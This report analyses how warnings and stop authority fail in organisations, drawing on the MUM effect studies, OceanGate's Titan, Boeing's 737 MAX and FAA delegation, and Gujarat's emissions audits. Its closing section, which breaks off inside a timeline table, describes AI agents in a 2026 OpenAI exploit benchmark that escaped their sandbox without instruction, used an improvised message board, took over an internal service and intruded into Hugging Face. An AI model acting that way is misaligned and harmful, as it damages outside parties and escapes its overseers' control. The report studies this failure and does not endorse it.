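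Feynman had found one part of the shuttle programme that reported bad news well. A separate group tested the flight software as if it were a demanding customer. The programme treated any error found at that stage as very serious, and the group had found only about six. The testers' job was to find faults, whereas Columbia's engineers had to persuade their managers to let them look for one. Some managers had still suggested cutting back the software tests because they were expensive.

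### Experiments on passing on bad news

Robert Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, simulated landings with two flat tyres after hearing about the foam. He sent his favourable results to many engineers in Houston but shared the worst case only with his managers and a few others. Psychologists call this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, short for "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

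The term "MUM effect" comes from an experiment that Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to rule out other explanations, such as a relationship with the recipient or an expected reward or punishment. Participants took a telephone message asking another student, whom they did not know, to call home about either good or bad news. They were more likely to tell him which kind of news it was when it was good.

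Later experiments suggest that people hold back bad news only partly out of fear for their own reputation. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, 309 people had good or bad news to give to someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by e-mail. They were more reluctant to give bad news, however they were contacted, and the results pointed more to a private fear of causing distress than to concern for reputation. Dibble (2008) tested whether people hold back from close friends for the friend's sake or their own in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*. In a similar experiment with 165 pairs of female students, participants shared good news faster than bad with both friends and strangers.

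*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports the same effect outside the laboratory. Researchers left "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. In every city except Madrid, when the message was important, people returned more of the cards with good news than with bad. The finders had no boss to please and would probably never meet the recipient. None of these experiments involved a chain of command, so they do not show how much bad news a company loses. But they suggest that a manager who never punishes anyone may still hear less bad news than good.

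### Reading a low number of reports

Tahira Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the injuries in the official logs of 38 construction contractors, which had 1,390 employees in total, with those in insurance records. They also surveyed employees about safety climate, meaning how seriously they thought their company took safety. Companies with a poor safety climate had left 81 per cent of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47 per cent at companies with a good one.

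For every 100 injuries that belonged in the log, the first group therefore recorded 19 and the second 53. A company with a poor climate could have 2.8 times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still report the same number. Even if the injury rate at Texas City was accurate, it was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Figures like these also cast doubt on whether a low rate shows that few people are getting hurt.

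Amy Edmondson (1996) expected better hospital teams to make fewer mistakes with medicines. She studied eight teams in two hospitals, using errors that medical researchers had identified from staff reports and patients' charts over about six months. Detected error rates differed roughly tenfold between teams, and were higher in teams with better leadership and working relationships. Another researcher then observed and interviewed the teams without knowing their error rates or Edmondson's explanation. He found that staff talked about mistakes more openly in the teams with more detected errors. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably reporting more errors, not making more. Eight teams are too few to confirm this, and nobody knew the true number of errors, but the study shows that a hospital could make a serious mistake by rewarding the team with the fewest reports.

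A fall in reports could mean that fewer events are happening or that people are reporting a smaller share of them. A manager can learn more by comparing the count with records that the same people do not control, as Probst did with insurance claims. Serious injuries are also harder to hide than small ones, so if the number of broken bones stays the same while reports of minor cuts fall by half, people have probably stopped reporting many of the cuts.

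A lack of reports is even harder to interpret. Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault in a plant, and a warning about it would have to pass through the five levels described earlier. If no warning arrives, the chance of a fault falls only to about 14 per cent, because two-thirds of real warnings would be lost on the way. It would fall to zero only if every fault produced a warning and every warning reached the top. Confidential reporting schemes can shorten the route, but they also depend on people's willingness to use them.

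## Who has the authority to stop the work

Even a complete and timely warning to the right person has no effect unless somebody can act on it. Stop authority is the power to halt an activity without first getting agreement from the people who want it to continue. Organisations often say they have given their staff this authority when they have given them a weaker one.

An employee with the right to object may say that the work is unsafe. If she also has the right to be heard, someone with authority over the work must consider her objection and answer it. But she can stop the work only if she has the right to halt it, and she is unlikely to use that right unless she is protected from punishment. Roger Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger and got a hearing, but his managers made the decision.

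Even with a perfect gauge, the operator of the toxic liquid tank cannot prevent an overflow if only the plant manager may interrupt a delivery and the manager refuses. Letting the operator close the valve himself may not be enough if the plant sacked the last operator who closed it unnecessarily. He will probably wait until he is sure that closing it is necessary, and by then it may be too late.

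### Who could stop a dive at OceanGate

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. OceanGate, an American company, had built it with a carbon fibre hull and charged customers for dives to the wreck, about 3,800 metres down. Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive, was the pilot. The fullest account is the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

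The Coast Guard's investigators found that Rush controlled every part of OceanGate's operations and engineering. He was also its chief pilot, primary investor and board secretary. Witnesses said he used board meetings to announce his plans. The company's safety manual called for a director of safety, but the investigators could not identify anyone who held the post, and several employees regarded Rush as the safety officer by default.

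The manual gave the power to stop a dive to the mission director, who oversaw each dive from the support ship but reported to Rush. In July 2021, the system for dropping Titan's ballast weights failed near the Titanic. The mission director told Rush to release the whole weight tray and come up. OceanGate had no spare tray, so this would have ended the season's dives. Rush instead proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until a backup system released other weights. After three and a half hours, the crew managed to drop part of the load and surface.

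In the message log, the co-pilot asks the crew on the ship to buy him a plane ticket home. The mission director also testified that Rush had told the passengers the company would go out of business unless they agreed to stay down, but the director had heard this from another crew member. The investigators concluded that Rush had overruled the mission director. He could do so easily because he had the controls and the mission director could only send text messages of up to 64 characters.

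Nobody outside the company was in a position to stop Titan either. According to the US Coast Guard, no government had registered, certified or inspected the submersible, and it had not been classed by a classification society, an independent organisation that checks a vessel's design and construction against published standards. OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists", which the investigators considered a misrepresentation that helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels. In 2018, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow established industry practice. He received a draft, complained by phone to the person who had initiated it, and continued with his plans.

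The second inquiry, the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), lists weak regulation as a contributing cause. A classification society could have refused to class Titan, but OceanGate didn't need its approval to dive.

### The complaint about the first hull

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, was responsible for the safety of crew and customers. On 18 January 2018 he submitted an inspection report on the first version of Titan. It listed 26 items that needed correction or further attention, and advised against using Titan in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. The next day he argued with Rush and other managers for two hours and asked for more tests of the hull. Rush said he had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that it was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take".

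OceanGate dismissed Lochridge on 23 January, citing the disagreement over the hull in its letter. The evidence for this is unusually good because the investigators had the letter and Rush's recording of the meeting. Lochridge had been free to object and had discussed his concerns at length, but the investigators found that the company took no action in response to his report.

On 6 February he complained to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, under a law that forbids retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. Correspondence from OSHA (2018) shows an investigator trying to arrange an interview the next day. In the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, Lochridge says OceanGate asked him in March to drop the complaint and demanded $10,000 for legal costs. In June it sued him, accusing him among other things of sharing confidential information with OSHA.

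OSHA received evidence from both sides but never began its investigation. The investigator later explained that he had a large backlog, and called the lawsuit "a big red flag". He had also e-mailed someone at the Coast Guard who no longer handled such complaints, and a forensic examination concluded that the message never arrived. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself. He withdrew the complaint on 13 December, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle.

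Lochridge withdrew his complaint after it had been open for ten months. The day before, Rush had taken the first hull down alone to 3,939 metres, so the kind of dive Lochridge was worried about took place before the process meant to protect him had finished. Even a ruling in his favour might not have kept Titan out of the water, because the law dealt with how OceanGate had treated him.

The US Coast Guard called the lack of a timely investigation a missed opportunity, and thought early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its plans. Lochridge testified that he believed an OSHA investigation might have prevented the tragedy, Sanchez and Hurley reported for CNN. That is possible but hard to establish, because his complaint concerned the first hull, and the one that imploded was a later replacement. OSHA now sends such complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox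 that duty staff monitor full time.

### What a dismissal does to everyone else

Retaliation removes one controller and also changes what the others expect if they speak up. Suppose five employees notice the same fault, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. If the company punishes somebody for an earlier report, and each person's chance falls to 10 per cent, the figure drops to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, so managers will probably not hear about a fault that the employees can see as clearly as before.

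In the spring of 2019, after Lochridge's dismissal, OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve the first hull for dives to the Titanic. He testified that the hull was flexing too much and that the monitoring system was giving alarms. Rush scheduled more test dives, and on 29 May a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the carbon fibre. The company made at least one more crewed dive in the cracked hull before retiring it, but never took it to the Titanic. OceanGate told customers that it had to cancel that year's expedition because of a problem with the support ship.

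OceanGate then dismissed the director of engineering. By his account, Rush told him that somebody had to take the blame for the hull and that it would not be Rush. The director had shown that his refusal could delay an expedition, but nothing protected him from being punished for refusing.

The post, whose earlier occupant had refused to approve the first hull, was vacant during the 2023 expedition. Its last holder testified that he had left early that year because OceanGate was compromising safety too much. The investigators inferred that Rush kept the post empty so that nobody could obstruct the dives, but lack of money may also have been a reason, since the company had asked employees to go without pay for a time.

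### The bang on Dive 80

On 15 July 2022, people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive. At the same moment, some of the gauges measuring how far the hull stretched or compressed showed an abrupt change. On the next three dives, the hull also responded differently to pressure at shallow depths. Both inquiries concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated. The NTSB found that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately.

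Rush had not been on the dive, but he heard about the noise at the debriefing and decided that the hull had probably shifted in its frame. The director of engineering noticed that some of the readings had changed and told him. Staff examined the outside of the submersible but did not remove the lining inside the hull. Titan dived to the Titanic again four days later. A contractor testified that when she raised the noise with another manager, that manager told her she had a bad attitude. The manager disputed her account.

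Three of the eight acoustic sensors on OceanGate's submersible Titan were probably not working, and the company plotted the strain readings against time. The change in the hull became obvious only after the accident, when investigators plotted the readings against depth. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate did not know the hull was damaged. The US Coast Guard left open whether the company had failed to review the readings, misunderstood them or deliberately ignored them. It found that nobody on the ship with authority over Titan's safety had the expertise to interpret them.

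Authority to stop the dives would not have helped if the person holding it had accepted Rush's explanation of the noise. But nobody needed to analyse the strain data to see that a loud noise with no confirmed cause called for a proper inspection of the hull, especially when the previous hull had cracked. OceanGate needed somebody who could insist on removing the lining before the next dive. The lack of anyone able to overrule Rush helps to explain why OceanGate kept using the hull, but not why it was weak in the first place, and the NTSB gave inadequate engineering as the probable cause of the implosion.

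### A veto that nobody has used

Imagine a safety officer at an aircraft company who can veto any test flight. She reports to the manager in charge of the schedule, gets a bonus if the aircraft is delivered on time, and has allowed all 40 flights so far. Perhaps her authority is real and no flight has warranted a veto, or she may be unwilling to risk her job by issuing one.

Suppose an officer has vetoed none of 40 flights. If one flight in 20 has a problem that deserves a veto, and an officer with real authority would always catch it and veto the flight, the chance that she would have had no reason to veto any of the 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. An officer with no real authority would certainly have vetoed none. Somebody who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that her authority is real at 0.13 / 1.13, or about 11 per cent. If only one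 flight in 200 has such a problem, that chance is about 45 per cent, so the unused veto is only weak evidence that she lacks authority. An auditor would therefore have to check the flight records to find out how often she had reason to object.

An unused veto can still be effective if engineers fix problems early because they expect the person who holds it to refuse. In that case, there should be records of repairs and postponed flights that followed that person's questions.

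OceanGate's safety manual required staff to cancel a dive after three significant safety issues, but investigators found no dive cancelled for that reason. Employees also said that pilots had to abandon a dive if the hull monitor counted 30 to 50 bursts of noise, but investigators found no such written rule, and no pilot had ever abandoned a dive because of the monitor. The log for the last dive of 2022 shows 40 acoustic incidents per sensor, which was apparently enough to require the pilot to abandon the dive.

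The best evidence of real authority would be a stop that cost the company a lot of money and turned out to be unnecessary, yet did not harm the career of the person who ordered it. An auditor should also ask who can restart the work. If the person in charge of the schedule can restart it an hour later, the safety officer can only pause it. If the safety officer must prove that the aircraft is dangerous to keep it on the ground, she faces the same reversed burden of proof as Thiokol's engineers.

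The company could run an unannounced drill in which she halts a flight, then check whether the work stops and whether she still gets her bonus. A drill would not show what happens when a stop threatens the company's survival. Her reporting line is probably a more serious conflict of interest than her bonus, because her manager may be able to fire her.

### What false stops cost

The usual objection to letting many people stop the work is that most of their stops will be unnecessary. These stops delay the work, and people may come to dismiss warnings, as the operator of the real tank did with an alarm that sounded about once a month. Stopping can also be dangerous. The Texas City explosion happened while staff were restarting a unit after a shutdown.

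Let *p* be the chance of an accident if work continues, *L* the cost of the accident, and *S* the cost of a stop, including the delay and any danger in stopping or restarting. If the stop would prevent the accident, it is worth its cost on average when

*p* × *L* > *S*

or, in other words, when *p* is greater than *S* / *L*. With invented figures of 200,000 dollars for a stop and 100 million dollars for an accident, the threshold is 1 in 500.

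| Chance of an accident if work continues | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $2 million | $200,000 | Stop |
| 1 in 500 | $200,000 | $200,000 | No difference |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | Continue |

When the chance of an accident is 1 in 50, on average 49 of every 50 stops are unnecessary. But 50 stops at 200,000 dollars each cost 10 million dollars and prevent an accident that would cost 100 million. A high proportion of unnecessary stops therefore does not show that too many people have the authority to stop the work. That objection is correct when the chance is 1 in 5,000, because each stop then costs ten times the loss it can be expected to prevent.

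The threshold also depends on what happens during a stop. If the inspection finds only half the dangerous faults, stopping is worthwhile only when the risk is above 1 in 250. If a short pause for a second opinion costs 20,000 dollars and works as well as a full stop, it breaks even at a risk of 1 in 5,000. A company can therefore let many people call a short pause and reserve longer stops for cases where the pause doesn't settle the question.

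People who stand to lose different things will set different thresholds. OceanGate spent its customers' advance payments on running the company, so cancelling an expedition threatened its survival, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on the customers. A chief executive who counted only the company's losses would continue too often. That cannot fully explain Rush's decisions, because he was also risking his own life. He had probably convinced himself that *p* was very small, and the calculation cannot correct a wrong estimate. Someone else with the authority to stop the work might also have misjudged the risk, but would have had less reason to want it to be small.

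## Inspectors who depend on the people they inspect

OceanGate could dive without anyone else's approval, whereas an aircraft manufacturer cannot sell an airliner in the United States until the FAA, which regulates aviation, has certified the design. Requiring outside approval seems a good remedy for a chief executive whom nobody can overrule, but the approval may be weak evidence that the product is safe if the inspector gets his salary, his information or his next contract from the company he inspects.

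Delegated oversight is an arrangement in which a regulator lets a firm check itself or pay someone else to do it. An auditor's conflict of interest is an incentive to report what the client wants. Regulatory capture is an outcome in which a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public.

Delegated oversight, conflict of interest and regulatory capture often occur together, but any of them can exist alone. Suppose the owner of the toxic liquid tank must have the gauge tested every year. If the regulator lets the owner's engineer do the test, it has delegated oversight. The engineer has a conflict of interest if the owner can sack him for failing the gauge, though he may still report honestly. A regulator that sends its own salaried inspectors has not delegated oversight, but tank owners may still have captured it, perhaps because its senior staff hope to work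 for them later. An investigator needs evidence about the regulator's decisions to show capture.

### How the 737 MAX's software gained power

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and flight-control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its conclusions about blame need checking against other inquiries.

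The MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines and their placement made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail.

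At first, MCAS was meant to work only at high speed, in conditions airline passengers would not normally experience, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly at lower speeds as it approached a stall, the loss of lift when the wing's angle is too steep. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

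The aircraft had two sensors for measuring the angle, but MCAS relied on only one. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after making MCAS more powerful. The chief project engineer told the House committee's staff that he had approved the change without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

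### What the FAA's staff and the pilots did not know

The meeting that approved the more powerful version of MCAS began at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 e-mailed the FAA to ask whether the company could leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The official who agreed worked in the group responsible for pilot training and did not know about the change to the software. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it either.

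Airline pilots therefore flew the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed. Boeing had a financial reason to keep pilot training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, and Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft. In 2013 Boeing employees had agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training.

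FAA staff also lacked an important test result. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a condition within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but found no record of sending any of them to the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to send them.

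The FAA's test pilots in Seattle learned of the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, and Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA many times. But the test pilots did not tell the office that oversaw Boeing or the group that handled training, and Boeing did not update the certification plans.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators and specialists, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). In a passage that the House committee quotes, the panel concluded that information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments, so nobody could easily see its implications. The panel thought that if the FAA had had the full details, it would probably have demanded a special paper on this use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower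 the elevator, the surface with which pilots raise and lower the nose. None of the 88 such papers produced during the certification was specifically about MCAS.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures had still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS (Centre for Aviation, *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes hindered*, 2021). Stricter enforcement of those procedures might therefore have made little difference.

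### Company employees who acted for the regulator

For more than 50 years, the FAA has let people in the industry approve work on its behalf. Under the older arrangement, it appointed individual engineers, who regularly dealt with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up a programme that let approved companies appoint and manage these people themselves. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, called authorized representatives. They acted for the FAA when they judged whether a design met the agency's rules, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

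The international panel counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Of these, 24 were engineers, or one for about every 60 representatives. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks, or 87 per cent. The FAA had originally kept the job of approving a safety analysis that covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it delegated that to Boeing too.

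The House committee found that representatives knew about several of the problems. At least four knew about the ten-second test. In 2016 one asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, as happened on both fatal flights. Colleagues explained the concern away, and the representative did not pass it to the FAA. In 2017 another agreed to a three-year delay in repairing an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors' readings differed. The alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, and the FAA learned of this only after the Lion Air crash.

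Not all of these omissions broke a rule. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce how many enquiries the engineers received. A representative who had raised a concern inside Boeing and received an answer had no duty to take it further. The new programme saved the FAA time but weakened a channel through which bad news had reached the agency.

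In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two former leaders of the MAX programme knew of the survey but dismissed undue pressure as a significant issue. Representatives can feel pressure without giving in to it, and the figures may be too high if people with complaints were more likely to reply, or too low if frightened employees avoided a company survey. But Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the international panel also found evidence of undue pressure on these employees.

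### The estimate of 15 more crashes

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that unless Boeing changed MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash and after authorities in China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

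The estimate assumed that nobody would fix the software, so it was not a forecast for the months that a repair would take. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over an assumed 30 years, the chance of at least one in any five months would be

1 − *e*^(−(15/30) × (5/12))

or about 19 per cent. The risk in early 2019 should have been lower than that on the FAA's assumptions, because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet. But it was still a very high risk by the standards of modern aviation. American airlines had lost one passenger in accidents between 2010 and 2018.

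The FAA repeatedly justified its decision by saying it lacked the data to ground the aircraft. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop the flights, as NASA's managers had done before Challenger. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate. He apparently made little use of the warning, although the agency's own analysts had produced it.

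### Whether Boeing had captured the FAA

The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture, and its evidence went beyond MCAS. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing over a rudder cable issue on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered a survey in 2019 and 2020, but 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions.

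This criticism came from Republicans as well as Democrats. A Senate Commerce Committee inquiry begun by a Republican chairman found that, during the MAX's recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Capture explains these episodes better than it explains the original approval of MCAS. The official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual did not know it had been redesigned, so he cannot have ignored the redesign to favour the company. Missing information and a shortage of engineers may be enough to explain the approval. Overruling a specialist does not prove capture by itself, since specialists are sometimes wrong, but managers who regularly did so at a company's request would be hard to defend. More complete reports would help an uninformed regulator much more than one whose managers already put the company's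 schedule first.

### The door plug and the partial return of delegation

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA the power to approve each new company representative, made companies liable to penalties for interfering with them, and required an expert panel to review Boeing and other manufacturers. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported in February 2024 that there was a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised how its representatives were managed, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and temporary layoffs.

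On 5 January 2024, a few weeks before the panel published its findings, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an exit the airline doesn't need. Everyone survived. In its 2025 report, the NTSB traced the accident to Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the plug so others could repair rivets, then closed it without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

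The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing. It also found that the FAA had contributed, because its inspections and audits had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with the same procedure. This failure differed from the approval of MCAS because the FAA had evidence from its own surveillance of the factory but did not use it well. Taking work back from Boeing's representatives would therefore not have been enough to fix it.

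In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations that included pressure on a representative. According to the agency, a Boeing employee pressed him to sign off a 737 MAX that he had decided did not comply with the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The penalties in the 2020 law had evidently not ended such pressure, but the case also suggests that some representatives resisted it.

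Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final certificates that new MAX and 787 aircraft need before they can fly. The FAA's own inspectors had issued them for the MAX since 2019 and for the 787 since 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. If the FAA's inspectors find many more defects in their weeks than Boeing's representatives find in theirs, the representatives are probably missing some. This comparison is fair only if Boeing cannot choose which aircraft come up in which week.

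### The Gujarat audit experiment

Economists had already made a strictly controlled comparison of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the pollution regulator. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe what happened when they changed these rules.

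Working with the regulator, researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new audit rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old rules. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers also did back-checks, returning to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit to measure the same emissions again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

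Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that the problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest individuals.

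The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another.) Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.09 between two groups of this size, so the result is probably real, although the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on false reporting. The largest cuts came from the plants with the worst emissions, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports therefore seem to have worked because the regulator was ready to act on them.

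A simple calculation helps to explain why the researchers changed several rules together. Let *V* be what a client's business is worth to an auditor, and *q* the extra chance of losing it if he reports a violation. Let *c* be the cost he avoids by inventing a reading, *d* the chance that somebody catches him, and *P* the penalty. An auditor who cares only about money will report falsely when

*q* × *V* + *c* > *d* × *P*

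The table below uses invented figures of 10,000 dollars for *V*, 0.5 for *q*, 500 dollars for *c* and 20,000 dollars for *P*. Back-checks raise *d* from 0.02 to 0.2, and random assignment reduces *q* to zero.

| Rules | Gain from a false report | Expected penalty | Does a false report pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses the auditor, few checks | $5,500 | $400 | Yes |
| Back-checks only | $5,500 | $4,000 | Yes |
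| Random assignment only | $500 | $400 | Yes |
| Both | $500 | $4,000 | No |

With these figures, neither reform is enough alone, though other figures could give a different answer. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants under the new rules received all the changes together.

### Why a randomised result carries more weight

The inquiries into Boeing had no comparison group. Investigators worked backwards from two crashes and found delegation, pressure on representatives, a tight schedule, a shortage of FAA engineers and badly designed software. They can show that a representative kept a concern inside Boeing, but not what the FAA would have done with it, or how many aircraft turned out safe although their makers faced the same conditions. A manufacturer with weak inspectors may also have weak engineers, in which case an investigator could easily attribute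 too much of the failure to the inspectors.

In Gujarat, a lottery decided which plants got the new rules, so clean plants, honest owners and strict local officials were about equally likely to end up in either group. The lottery also tended to balance differences that nobody measured. If the groups later differed by more than chance would explain, the new rules were probably the cause. The study also covered 473 plants, while an accident inquiry usually examines one or two events.

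This confidence applies to audits of smoke and waste water in one Indian state. An engineer can repeat an emissions reading within days, but judging whether new flight software is safe takes expertise and may depend on assumptions about how pilots behave. The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can change what they report. It is only indirect evidence about how many crashes a similar reform would prevent, and it would be unethical to run that experiment on airliners. Accident inquiries are still better for finding out how a particular warning got lost.

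### The case for delegation

The usual defence of delegation is that regulators have too few people and know less than the manufacturer about its products. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, and flying in the United States was very safe over that decade. A regulator that did all this work itself would have to recruit many more specialists from the same industry, and it might still understand the designs less well than the manufacturers do.

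This is a good argument for letting company engineers do much of the checking, but it does not justify letting the company control their careers or leaving the regulator without experts. Somebody at the FAA had to recognise that MCAS was new and dangerous before the agency could decide to keep the review of it in-house. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that, two years after the second crash, the inspector general found that the FAA was still short of engineering resources and did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's representatives.

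More inspections alone may achieve little. In a later experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same four economists worked with the regulator to inspect some plants twice as often, and compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections went to plants chosen at random, and turned up fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's inspectors found when they chose the plants themselves. In 2015 the inspector general had noticed a similar problem at the FAA, whose oversight often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious hazards.

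A regulator can make better use of scarce staff by removing the company's hold over the people who check it. Where many qualified auditors are available, as in Gujarat, the regulator can assign them and pay them from a common fund that companies pay into. This is harder in aircraft design, since the people who understand a new system well enough to check it may all work for the manufacturer. The regulator can then approve their appointment, require its own consent before the company dismisses them or cuts their pay, and let them contact the regulator's engineers directly. Even an unpaid reviewer depends on the company if it decides what he may see, as happened with outside reviewers at OpenAI in 2026.

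Random back-checks let a small staff detect habitual false reporting. Suppose a company's representatives approve 100 items and the regulator repeats ten of the checks at random. If 20 approvals are wrong, the regulator has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 10 per cent. A single wrong approval can be enough to destroy an aircraft, so the regulator must also identify the new and most dangerous features and examine them itself. It must be told about late changes, such as an increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, before it decides which approvals to leave to the company.

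## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 as a control failure

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the systems to attack it. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, did not realise that its own tests were responsible until a week after the intrusion had ended. It published a technical report in August, which is outsiders' main source on who at the company knew what.

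The systems were agents, AI models that can use a computer and work on a task for a long time without supervision. Their task came from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sealed environment, called a sandbox, to keep the agents off the internet.

The safety constraint was that the agents must not reach any system outside the test. The sandbox was supposed to enforce this whether or not anyone was watching, like the overflow pipe on the tank. Once the sandbox failed, somebody had to notice and stop the run. The controllers were then the engineers running the tests, the on-call responders, the security managers and the executives above them.

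### From the first sighting to the attribution

The dates in the table are OpenAI's, but the last column, which assigns each missed chance to a part of the control loop, is this report's analysis. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew and did | Distance from the start of the intrusion on 11 July | What failed |
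|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | 46 days before | Feedback led to no known action |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | 14 days before | Feedback discounted |
| 5 and 6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and repaired it | 6 days before | Feedback filtered, so the repair was too narrow |
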